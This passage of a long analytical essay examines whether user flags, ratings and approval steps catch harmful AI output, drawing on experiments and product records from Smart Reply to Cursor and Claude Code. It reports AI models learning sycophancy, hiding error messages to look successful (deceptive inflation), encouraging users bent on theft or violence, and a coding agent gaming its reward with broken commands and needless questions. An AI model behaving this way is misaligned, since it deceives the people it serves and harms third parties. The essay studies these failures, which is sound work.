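A second independent flag on the same output multiplies the odds that it is bad by 100 again, which raises the probability to 99%. Social networks can wait for a second flag because many people see the same post. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so the developer has to group similar replies and count the flags on the group. Five flags are stronger evidence of harm after ten views than after a million, so *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News* (2017) estimates how harmful a story is from both its flags and its exposures.

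But the calculation only works if the errors are independent, and often they aren't. Fifty flags from one organised campaign, for example, provide about as much evidence as a single flag. According to *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), people also use flags to object to a post's politics, to join an organised campaign to remove it, or to pursue a vendetta.

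Honest users can all err in the same direction too. *WildReward* (2026), which builds training data from real conversations, notes that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. An automatic check found about 572 of these unjustified complaints, compared with about 186,000 entries in the finished dataset. That is a tiny share, but the complaints all push the model towards granting requests it should refuse.

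Tschiatschek and colleagues address this by having an expert check a few items every day and using the verdicts to estimate how accurate each user is. The system can then give reliable users more weight, and can even learn from a user who is always wrong by assuming the opposite. But it needs several checked flags from a user to estimate that user's accuracy well, and people who flag something once a year won't provide enough.

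Some communities flag well without all this. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) concluded that abuse reports on Yahoo Answers were very likely to be valid. Its evidence includes a correlation between how many reports a user made and how many of them proved valid (0.80 for questions, 0.92 for answers). This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would be perfect even if exactly half of every user's reports were valid. Yahoo's users were also judging public posts against written rules, which is probably easier than deciding whether a chatbot's condolences are warm enough.

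### Why approval and appropriateness part ways

Even if users read carefully and flag honestly, a problem remains when developers train a model to win approval. In the third model, people ask a chatbot what it thinks of a weak business plan, and it can answer in one of three styles. The numbers are again invented.

| Style of answer | Users who approve | Answers that suit the user's situation |
|---|---|---|
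| Rude | 20% | 40% |
| Frank and kind | 70% | 90% |
| Flattering | 80% | 50% |

Training for approval first moves the model from rude to frank, which raises both approval and the share of suitable answers. Further training moves it from frank to flattering, which raises approval by another ten points but lowers the share of suitable answers from 90% to 50%. A developer who watches only the approval rate sees steady progress. The end result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

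More feedback doesn't help here, since a million ratings would only confirm that flattery gets 80%. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for people who see only part of what an AI system did. If they judge sensibly based on what they believe happened, standard training favours whatever looks best to them, even with unlimited comparisons.

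The proof compares how good a result looks, G_obs, with how good it is, G. The overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). Suppose that what people see is fully determined by what happened, and that training settles on a behaviour that looks best but isn't. Compared with a truly best behaviour that looks worse, it must then do at least one of two things. It may make people overestimate the result more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or it may do worse at the task while making people underestimate the result less, which they call overjustification.

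In one example of inflation, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A user who isn't suspicious enough rates a clean log above one that shows an error, so the assistant learns to hide errors. Overjustification is like a doctoral student spending the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

Lang and colleagues show that correcting for what users can't see sometimes works, but only if the developer knows what users believe when they see a given result. Even that may not be enough in the software example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no rating can distinguish the two cases.

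*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports the same limit in a small customer-service model that trained every night on conversations its simulated customers seemed happy with. The customers couldn't see the database where the model made its changes. In four-fifths of the conversations it learned from, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. The thanks were sincere, and a separate program had classified them correctly.

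Users can also judge too early even when they see everything that matters, because most people rate advice when they get it, before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with 200 people in a simulated shop. They compared a chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation with one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the buyer needed. Another language model supplied the training ratings for both chatbots.

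The shoppers at first rated the two chatbots about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first and 23% with the second. A thumbs-up button under a fresh answer collects the earlier kind of rating, which barely differed between the two chatbots.

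### Pushing a score too far

Flattery biases the ratings, but too much optimisation causes problems even when the ratings are honest. Developers usually train a reward model to score outputs based on human judgements, then train the main model to get high scores. The reward model makes mistakes, and with too much training the main model drifts towards outputs whose scores are too high.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treated the scores of one "gold" reward model as the truth and trained other reward models to imitate it. When a language model was trained to raise its score from an imitation, its gold score first rose and then fell. The same happened when software generated many outputs and kept the one the imitation scored highest. Products that show users only the top-ranked draft select outputs the same way, as does a user who always picks the most pleasing of three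 drafts.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on how far training can go before this happens in a simplified setting. The gain over the original model grows at most roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. M is the number of comparisons people made, and K measures how far training has moved the model's output probabilities from where they started. Once K exceeds log M, more training adds nothing and may do harm.

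The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons from a large gold model. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the ceiling by only about 41%. This estimate assumes honest judgements with random errors. If ratings favour flattery, collecting more of them would let a developer approach the wrong target a little faster.

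### People who never see the draft

All three models leave out how bad each output is, so a clumsy sentence and a death threat each count as one bad output. They also leave out harm that no single draft reveals. If an assistant's reference letters describe women as warm and men as brilliant, a manager who approves one letter sees a favorable letter and can't see the pattern from it.

Most seriously, they leave out everybody except the user. The bereaved colleague has no part in the acceptance step, which still protects her fairly well because the user doesn't want to hurt her. It fails completely when the user does want to hurt somebody. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 people with a single draft want a message that humiliates a classmate, get one and send it. The slip-through rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. These 20 people overlooked nothing, and more alternatives would only help them find a crueller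 version.

Feedback can make this worse. A personalised filter that learns from what the user accepts would let more such messages through, and a model trained on the user's approval would get better at writing them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran simulations for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* in which some users wanted to steal or act violently and gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them and even advised them on how to do it. Training on the complaints about correct refusals in *WildReward* could have a similar effect, because a refusal that protects somebody else looks to the user like bad service.

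Google requires a reporting button inside the app, but the classmate can't use it, because the humiliating message arrives by text or email with no sign of which product generated it. Protecting the classmate requires controls that don't depend on the user's approval, such as a general filter or a model that refuses to write such messages, and a way for people outside the app to complain to the company behind it.

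## Experiments on accepting suggestions and choosing among several

The calculations in the previous section assumed that users overlook a fixed share of bad drafts and pick at random among those that look fine. Experiments show how people treat suggestions, but mostly as a by-product of measuring how fast people write, what they believe afterwards and how satisfied they are. Only one of the experiments described here counted the messages people sent that were unsuitable for the situation.

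### What extra suggestions cost

Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, asked 156 people to write four short emails each, such as birthday wishes to a boss or a request for a job reference. Each person wrote one email with no suggestions and the others with one, three and six suggestions at a time, in varying order. The suggestions were phrases of up to four words, which appeared whenever the writer paused for a quarter of a second.

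| Phrases shown | Lists from which people took and kept a phrase | Accepted phrases that people edited | Time to choose a phrase | Time per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 196 s |
| One | 10% | 26% | 2.4 s | 188 s |
| Three | 15% | 20% | 4.0 s | 209 s |
| Six | 19% | 18% | 5.5 s | 247 s |

People accepted a suggested phrase more often when they had several to choose from, but offering six phrases instead of one didn't quite double how often they did so. Writing an email took 51 seconds longer with six phrases than with none, while the differences between none, one and three were small enough to be due to chance. People typically said six phrases were too many, and most (62%) called three "just right". Gmail's Smart Reply, which offers two or three short replies, doesn't exceed that number.

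The phrases came from GPT-2, which is primitive by current standards, so the acceptance rates are out of date. But reading six phrases still takes people about as long, and a chatbot that offers three full drafts gives them far more to read than this editor did.

Buschek and colleagues take the falling share of edits as a sign that people with more choice found phrases that fitted better. That is plausible, but the logs are also consistent with people having less patience to check the phrase they pick after reading six.

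With six phrases on screen, people took the first one 5.8% of the time and the last one 1.6% of the time. The software listed the phrases the model considered most likely first, so the top phrase may have been better, or people may have stopped reading before the end of the list. Either way, whoever decides the order of the drafts has some influence over which one gets used.

The suggestions also made the emails blander. In the birthday emails, phrases such as "have a lovely day" were 14 times as common when people wrote without suggestions, while variants of "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with them. Opening a birthday email like a business letter is arguably a very mild case of inappropriate output, and people approved every one of those phrases themselves.

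Non-native speakers of English responded more strongly to extra phrases than native speakers did, and their emails contained about 50% more suggested words. It makes sense that people who find writing harder would get more from the help. Non-native speakers may also be the least likely to notice when an English phrase is too curt or too familiar, but the experiment didn't test this.

### When two answers disagree

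A second answer can alert readers to a possible error as well as give them an alternative. If a chatbot gives two different countries in answer to the same question, at least one must be wrong, and readers can see that without any expertise.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The researchers used ChatGPT to write passages with the right answer (the United Kingdom) and passages with a wrong one (Germany), then edited them to match in structure and detail. Participants first gave their own answer. They then read one, two or three passages and answered three comprehension questions. They could not search the web while reading.

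People who saw conflicting passages had a lower opinion of the AI. On average, they understood the text about as well as people whose passages agreed. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups, such as how many of the passages were correct, disagreement improved comprehension for people who read two passages but made no clear difference for people who read three.

When shown a third passage, readers seem to have gone with the majority answer instead of working out which was right. One participant felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Two conflicting passages have no majority, so readers have to go back to the text or to what they already know. When Lee and colleagues used their data to simulate models of different accuracy, two passages gave better comprehension than one at every level, but three gave worse comprehension than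 one unless the model was almost always right.

Many people in the experiment also abandoned a correct answer. Of the 19 participants who had correctly named the United Kingdom and then read only passages that gave Germany as the answer, 18 switched to Germany. Of another 16 who had also been right but read two wrong passages and one correct one, 11 switched. The correct passage seems to have helped some people keep their answer, although the groups are tiny. The researchers had also presented the task as reading comprehension, so some people may have reported what they had read rather than what they believed.

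*One vs. Many* varied the number of answers, but a single reply can also present both sides. According to *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), people who checked claims using a model's explanations relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. They relied on them less when the explanations covered both why the claim might be true and why it might be false. But they still did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine, so more text from the same model is a poor replacement for a source that doesn't share its mistakes.

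Both experiments concern facts, where answers can openly contradict each other. In matters of tact, two drafts can differ without either being false. If one condolence email mentions the missed deadline and another leaves it out, the user has to notice the difference and understand why it matters. Seeing the two emails side by side may well help.

### Giving up one's own judgement

Researchers can study over-reliance on machines, which the EU's AI Act calls automation bias, with very simple tasks. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. They then saw an algorithm's answer and could keep or change their own. They changed it in about 33% of trials when the algorithm's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% when it matched.

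Changing one's mind isn't always a mistake. The researchers had told participants that the algorithm was trained for this task, so it might well have been better at it than they were. But it was biased, and participants had no good way of finding out.

These participants had their own answer before they saw the algorithm's, but a person who opens an email and finds a finished reply often has none. That person is more prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one sees. Someone who would otherwise have declined an invitation firmly may read a warm, non-committal draft and edit it only as far as "maybe".

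*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, from 2025, comes closer to output that many people would call inappropriate. Participants chose character traits for men and women, first alone and then with an AI's recommendations. Their choices became more stereotyped when the recommendations followed gender stereotypes, and the bias reversed when the recommendations went against them. The results were similar whether the recommendations came without explanation or with short character descriptions written by GPT-3.5.

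Developers could take some comfort from the reversal, because suggestions can evidently move people away from a stereotype too. But influence in either direction makes the acceptance step less reliable. The person who is supposed to catch a biased suggestion becomes more biased by looking at it, at least while the suggestions are on screen.

### Writing with a one-sided assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest test of whether having to approve suggestions protects the user. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant that suggested a continuation in grey whenever they paused. They could accept it one word at a time, ask for a different suggestion or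 keep typing.

The acceptance step was about as strict as possible, since no word from the model entered the post until the writer accepted it. The writers didn't know that the researchers had instructed the model, GPT-3, to produce text supporting one side. One group got suggestions that social media is good for society, and the other got suggestions that it is bad.

Five hundred other people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. The researchers estimated that writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

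Convenience accounted for some of the effect. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, at 0.38 points on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society). But it was still 0.20 points among people who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences, which is plenty of time. Most participants also did most of the writing themselves. They wrote 63% of their sentences without the model's help and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model.

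The writers' stated opinions also moved, but by less. In a survey later in the same session, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by a similar amount. Both shifts were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers did not check whether they lasted until the next day. They also did not ask for opinions beforehand, because people might then have stuck to their first answer. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but without earlier answers it can't identify which individuals changed their minds.

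Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Users apparently review suggestions least well when they like them, which is also when they accept the most.

An attentive reviewer would also have had trouble, because the individual suggestions were unobjectionable. One could reasonably write, for example, that social media helps people feel part of a community. The problem was what the assistant kept leaving out, which a person who approves text one word at a time never sees. The manager in the previous section, who signs biased reference letters one at a time, misses the pattern in the same way.

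Jakesch and colleagues built their assistant to strongly favor one side, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported that side. Ordinary assistants are presumably less biased on most topics. The experiment therefore shows how a biased model can influence people who are free to reject its suggestions, but not how often this happens in real products.

### Why refusing the words is not enough

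Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this to weightier topics in a study that *Science Advances* published in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, and standardised testing in schools, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that more than 2,500 people took part and that the effect was similar across topics and political leanings.

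PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Refusing the suggestions didn't prevent the shift, which also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who didn't accept a single suggested word. Because those participants selected themselves, they may differ from the others in relevant ways, which makes this comparison weaker than the randomised one.

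Users have to read a suggestion before they can refuse it, as with Gemini's threatening message. Beyond that, several mechanisms are possible, and the experiments don't show which matters most.

The suggestions might have influenced people by offering arguments they hadn't thought of. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the influence, because persuasion by argument should build up gradually, and the posts in their experiment already leaned towards the assistant's side in the first sentence. People might also defer to an assistant that seems expert. Among participants whose view the assistant shared, 84% called it knowledgeable, but their comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

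A third explanation is self-perception theory, which holds that people without firm views work out what they think partly from what they have just said or written. Someone who accepts three suggested words in favour of social media has argued for it, and may adjust their opinion to match. Williams-Ceci and Naaman's team also attributes its results to users writing the slanted view themselves. This fits the team's finding that autocomplete shifted people's opinions more than a ready-made list of arguments did.

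This explanation fits less well with the people who accepted nothing, unless they put the suggested ideas into their own words. Interruption may explain some of the rest, because a suggestion arrives mid-thought and the writer stops to consider it. Even a writer who rejects a line about online communities has spent a few seconds thinking about them, and may use the next sentence to argue with the suggestion instead of making their intended point.

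The researchers warned some participants about the slant before the writing task and told others about it straight after, but neither measure reduced the shift, PsyPost reports. Telling people should help if they are influenced because they don't notice the slant, and the researchers had expected it to because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

This result is discouraging for products that rely on small print to get users to check the output, but it doesn't prove that warnings are useless everywhere. Users reminded to look for insults or wrong dates know what to look for, while those warned about bias have to work out what a balanced set of suggestions would have looked like.

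### Choosing sentence by sentence

Perhaps users do badly because accepting or rejecting a whole text is too crude. Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Content-Driven Local Response*, built an email tool for phones with much finer control. The user taps a sentence in the incoming email and gets suggestions for answering it, or types an answer. The AI can then turn these pieces into a complete reply and mark its changes for approval. All these AI features are optional.

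In the experiment, 126 people answered nine emails each. They wrote three replies without AI, three with the new tool, and three with the kind of tool most email apps now have, which drafts the whole reply at once.

Before each email, participants read a short briefing that they were supposed to take into account, for example that they would be away on the date of a school reunion. The AI never saw the briefing, so it could suggest a fluent, polite reply that was completely wrong for that user, and the researchers could count how many such replies people sent. They had added the briefings because in a pilot study, nearly 80% of the suggestions that people accepted had come without any input from the user.

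| | Typing only | Whole draft by AI | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that missed a key point of the briefing | 13% | 18% | 23% |
| Average time per email | 3.2 min | 2.0 min | 3.0 min |
| Participants who liked this way best | 4% | 49% | 44% |

The tool with the finest control let through more unsuitable replies than any other. Zindulka and colleagues attribute this to convenience. Suggestions appeared as soon as a participant tapped a sentence, and participants did not edit 92% of the ones they accepted. A design that asks for more decisions also gives users more chances to take the easy option.

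What participants told the AI beforehand mattered more than which tool they used. In 83 cases, participants had the AI write a full reply without giving it any input, and 49% of those replies missed a key point. Once the researchers accounted for these cases, whole drafts did no worse than typing. Participants rejected some bad drafts. They turned down the result and asked for another about half the time when they gave the whole-draft tool no instruction, compared with 23% when they gave one. But they still accepted many others, even though they had just read the briefing and could reopen it at any time.

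This is the closest these experiments come to measuring the slip-through rate from the previous section, but the researchers counted only the unsuitable replies that people sent, not the unsuitable drafts they saw and refused. Participants were paid, wanted to finish, and had no real friend waiting for an answer, so they were probably more careless than usual. The model was also small, and an assistant with access to the user's calendar would have detected the clash with the reunion. But most of the replies that missed the point would have been believable, and real users also have to catch believable mistakes.

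Researchers could use the same method to study tact by planting drafts they know to be hurtful, showing people one, three or six at a time, and counting how many of the hurtful ones they send. Buschek, Lee, Jakesch and their colleagues did not do this, so their results bear on offensive output only indirectly. These experiments also deal mostly with short texts. Review may work quite differently for pictures, which people can take in at a glance, and for code, which they can run to test.

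Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, built a tool that asks for the user's input before drafting a reply to an email. It reads the incoming email and asks a few multiple-choice questions about what the user wants to say. In a controlled experiment with 12 people and a field study with 8, answering the questions took less work than writing instructions for the AI, and the emails were about as good.

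But the questions made people feel less in control, even though someone who has answered several pointed questions has probably told the system more than someone who typed "decline politely". Twenty people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that how much influence users feel they have can differ from how much they actually have.

### Feeling in control

The phone experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants rated their control over the content lower with either AI tool than when typing. Their ratings were about the same for both tools, although one let them decide about each sentence and the other gave them a finished email.

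In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite case, controls that do nothing. They gave people settings for a social media feed in two studies, one with interviews and one online. People were more satisfied with their feed when it came with settings, whether or not the settings worked, an effect the researchers compared to a placebo. Users can't see the posts a different setting would have shown them, so they have little chance of finding out whether the settings work.

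The effect may be weaker than it first seemed. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), which Vaccaro also co-wrote, found a much smaller one. So a company can't count on a non-working setting to keep its users happy. But satisfaction is still poor evidence that a setting works, as it was with eBay's mock-up form.

Filters for AI output are at least as hard for users to check as the order of a feed, because a working filter removes the outputs that would show it works. Vaccaro and colleagues also noticed that users often blamed themselves when a feed didn't turn out as expected, even if the settings had been random. Someone who switches on a filter and still gets a cruel reply may likewise assume they set it up wrongly and never report the problem.

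## Records from suggestion tools in daily use

Unlike the researchers in the previous section, companies that build suggestion tools can observe millions of people doing their own work, and some have published their findings. They mostly report how often users accepted suggestions. Several also describe limiting what the tool could suggest, even though users had to approve every word.

### How Smart Reply chose its three replies

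In November 2015, Google added Smart Reply to Inbox, an email app it has since closed. The feature showed three short replies below some incoming emails. Tapping one put it into a draft, which the user could edit or send. The technology is long out of date, but *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes every step of it.

First, a small neural network estimated how likely the user was to answer the email from a phone. It used the words of the email and other signals, such as whether the sender was in the user's address book. If the score was too low, the user saw no suggestions. Google intended this step to screen out newsletters, which need no answer, and sensitive topics, which need more than a short one. Only about 11% of messages passed. However, the network was trained on emails labelled only by whether the recipient had answered. People do answer emails about sensitive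 topics, such as a death, so the labels did not separate these from other emails that get answers.

The replies came from a fixed pool. Google's model could generate its own, but it had learned from real emails, where common phrases include "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". Kannan and colleagues thought that a list of banned words would stop swearing but not offensive replies made of ordinary words. They therefore collected a few million frequent sentences and used software to sort them by intent, such as thanking or apologising, starting from about 100 groups defined by hand. Human raters then judged whether the top sentences in each group belonged there, which checked the sentences' meaning more than their tact.

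A larger network ranked the replies in the pool by how likely each was as an answer to the email. The software lowered the scores of replies that would fit almost any email, such as "Yes!".

Taking the top three from this ranking would have given users very little choice. For the email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the ten best replies all meant yes. So the software went down the list and skipped any reply whose intent it had already covered. If the top two replies then included a clear yes and none of the top three was a no, it replaced the third with the highest-scoring no. For the meeting email, the user could tap "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" or "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

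Kannan and colleagues tested this step on live accounts. When they switched it off and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms. With the step on, 45% of the replies people used came from the first position, 35% from the second and 20% from the third, which usually held the contrasting option. Making the options differ evidently helped, though most people who clicked would have found a reply to use anyway. The click rate can't show whether anyone who wanted to decline sent a convenient yes when no refusal was offered.

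### "I love you" and other failures

According to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), the first prototype offered three versions of the same reply and suggested "I love you" in answer to almost anything. The diversity rule later fixed the repetition.

The New Yorker's *Google's New Autoreply Sounds Great!!!!* (2015) reported that "I love you" was the most common suggestion in early versions of Google's autoreply tool. The testers were Google staff, who apparently wrote it to each other a lot. The model had learned to produce likely replies, so when an email contained little useful information, it suggested phrases that were common across all emails. It also had no information about the sender's relationship to the user, so it suggested the same replies for a boss as for a sibling. No general filter would block "I love you", because it is a good reply to some emails.

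The engineers adjusted each reply's score for how common the reply was overall, so a reply had to suit the particular email to rank highly. Google's *Computer, respond to this email*, the product announcement with the same title, credits feedback from staff for making the suggestions safe for work. This is a small example of feedback reducing inappropriate output, but the feedback came from employees, and engineers looked for the cause and changed the scoring. The announcement also promises that the replies users choose or ignore will improve later suggestions, but it doesn't explain how.

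After the launch, the complaints were mostly about tone. Purtill (2018), in *Gmail smart compose*, reports that early versions often suggested "Sweet!" and "Awesome!", which many people found off-putting in professional emails. Others liked the suggestions because "Got it, thanks" was safer than the snide reply they were tempted to write. Purtill thought the suggestions were easy to overrule. Still, problematic reply suggestions were a serious enough problem for Robertson and colleagues to study.

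Google soon replaced the ranking model with a faster one. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, measured its quality by how often users clicked on a suggestion they were shown. An early version got 67% as many clicks as the old system because it tended to suggest long, specific replies. When the team raised the scores of common phrases, the figure rose to 88%. Asked whether a document had been printed, the early version suggested "It's printed", "I have printed it" and "Yes, all done". After the change, the model suggested "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't". Users click more often on replies that fit many situations, which are rarely offensive but rather bland, like the birthday emails in Buschek and colleagues' experiment.

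### Why Gmail stopped suggesting "him" and "her"

Smart Compose, which Gmail introduced in May 2018, shows a possible ending to the user's sentence in grey, and the user can accept it or keep typing. In January 2018, a Google scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week", and the tool suggested "Do you want to meet him?", according to *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*, a Reuters story published by Global News. *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019) reports that the tool suggested "her" when the sentence was about a nurse.

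The team of about 15 tried several workarounds, but none removed the bias well enough to be worth using. It then blocked every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun. Google told Mashable that this rule had been in place since the launch. The rule was easy to apply because the software builds a suggestion word by word from several candidates and can drop any candidate with an unwanted word. Google also blocked swearing, slurs, and mentions of tragic events and its business rivals in its predictive tools.

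Google stopped suggesting "him" even though users could have ignored the word by typing on. Paul Lambert, the product manager, told Reuters that gender was "a big, big thing" to get wrong and that a wrong guess might offend users. As with Gemini's threatening message, users could refuse the suggestion only after seeing it, when it might already have offended them.

The other likely reasons are inferences from how the tool works. A hurried user could easily accept a mistaken "him" because it is believable, and the investor who later reads the email had no say in it. As with the biased reference letters, a user writing one email can't see the pattern of male pronouns for investors and female pronouns for nurses, but a company can test for it. Gmail had 1.5 billion users, so a journalist would probably have found the pattern before long, and Google had a team trying to find such embarrassments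 first.

The restriction also inconvenienced users very little. It affected fewer than 1% of the suggestions, and anyone who wanted to write "him" could type three letters. Smart Reply users who get no suggestions likewise still have an ordinary email program. This remedy works much better for tools that don't have to offer text than for a chatbot asked for a biography, which can't avoid the problem by leaving out the pronouns.

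Gmail did adapt Smart Compose to individual users in another way. For each user, Google trained a small model on the emails that person had sent in the past few months, then mixed its word probabilities with those of the general model:

P_final = α × P_personal + (1 − α) × P_global

In tests on stored data, the mixture worked best with α at 0.4. After Google launched it, the click rate on suggestions rose by about 6%. The personal model helps with names and phrasing the user already uses, but it has no information about which suggestions the user found hurtful. Users could report hurtful suggestions on a form in Gmail's settings, but Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* says only that feedback "can help us improve".

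### News summaries that nobody approved

Apple's notification summaries had no acceptance step. The software shortened a notification and displayed the result on the phone's screen, where the owner read it as news. In December 2024, one summary under the BBC's name falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Others named a fake darts champion and stated that a tennis player had come out, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*.

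The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the BBC complained in December and that Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. After more criticism from publishers and press groups, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps later that month.

Apple had told the BBC that the summaries were optional and that it was improving them with the help of user feedback. Neither helped the BBC, whose name appeared above a false report but which, not being the user, could not switch the summaries off or rate them. User feedback was also a poor way to find this kind of error, because a reader who believes that Mangione is dead has no reason to complain. The complaints that got the feature suspended came from outside the product, from large news organisations that could make their case in public.

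Apple continued to summarize notifications from other kinds of apps, which could include a breakup message from a girlfriend, but now showed the summaries in italics. Silicon Republic reported that users would also be able to turn summaries off for a single app from the lock screen.

Apple brought back the news summaries in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a screen where users choose whether to have them, a red warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning, and an option to report concerns. The finished iOS 26 kept the summaries, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*. Even with these additions, users didn't approve each summary. Requiring them to would be hard, because checking a summary means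 reading the original, which the summary is supposed to make unnecessary.

Apple's model also makes the kind of guess that Google banned. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates technology companies, tested the model on 70,000 work scenarios in which it was unclear who a pronoun referred to. The summary tied the pronoun to one profession in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, which is about half of all the summaries. The investigators wrote the scenarios to be ambiguous, so real notifications will trigger this much less often. But someone who reads only the summary can't tell that the original was ambiguous.

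### Retraining a code editor on the Tab key

Programmers accept and reject suggestions all day, so coding tools collect far more data than an email app does. Cursor is a code editor that predicts the programmer's next change and shows it on screen, where the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company retrains its prediction model on what programmers accept and reject. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day and shows a suggestion only when it is confident enough.

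In the simplified version they describe, the model earns 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only if p is more than 25%, so the best policy is to show only suggestions with at least that chance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

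Training makes choices that earned a high reward more likely and the others less likely. This method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version no longer reflect what the model would do. Cursor therefore gives users a new version, collects their decisions and trains again. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours, so implicit feedback changes the model for everybody on the same day.

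C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the resulting model's release to 12 September 2025. The model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

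That is good evidence that user feedback can reduce *unwanted* output in a product people use. It is much weaker evidence about inappropriate output, because the reward depends only on whether the user presses Tab. If 60% of programmers would accept a piece of code with a security hole, its average reward is 0.35 points, the same as for sound code with that acceptance rate, and training makes both more likely. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted suggestions contained errors.

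Acceptance rates can also mislead a tool's developer about how useful its suggestions are. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that its coding assistant, Copilot, originally aimed for the highest acceptance rate, and that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted text stays in the code. This catches suggestions that a programmer accepts and soon deletes, but it still counts code with a security hole that nobody has noticed.

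Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that edits code by itself, and gave users a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, the agent's edits survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The agent also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, by sending broken commands and by putting off edits with unnecessary questions. A team that looks only at the scores could mistake this for the caution that Microsoft's guidelines recommend.

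### Approving an agent's actions by habit

Some agents ask for permission before each step of a task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users checked them, because most were probably for harmless commands. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. People do reject proposals when they get one substantial thing to judge, although the rejected plans may simply have been poor.

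Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

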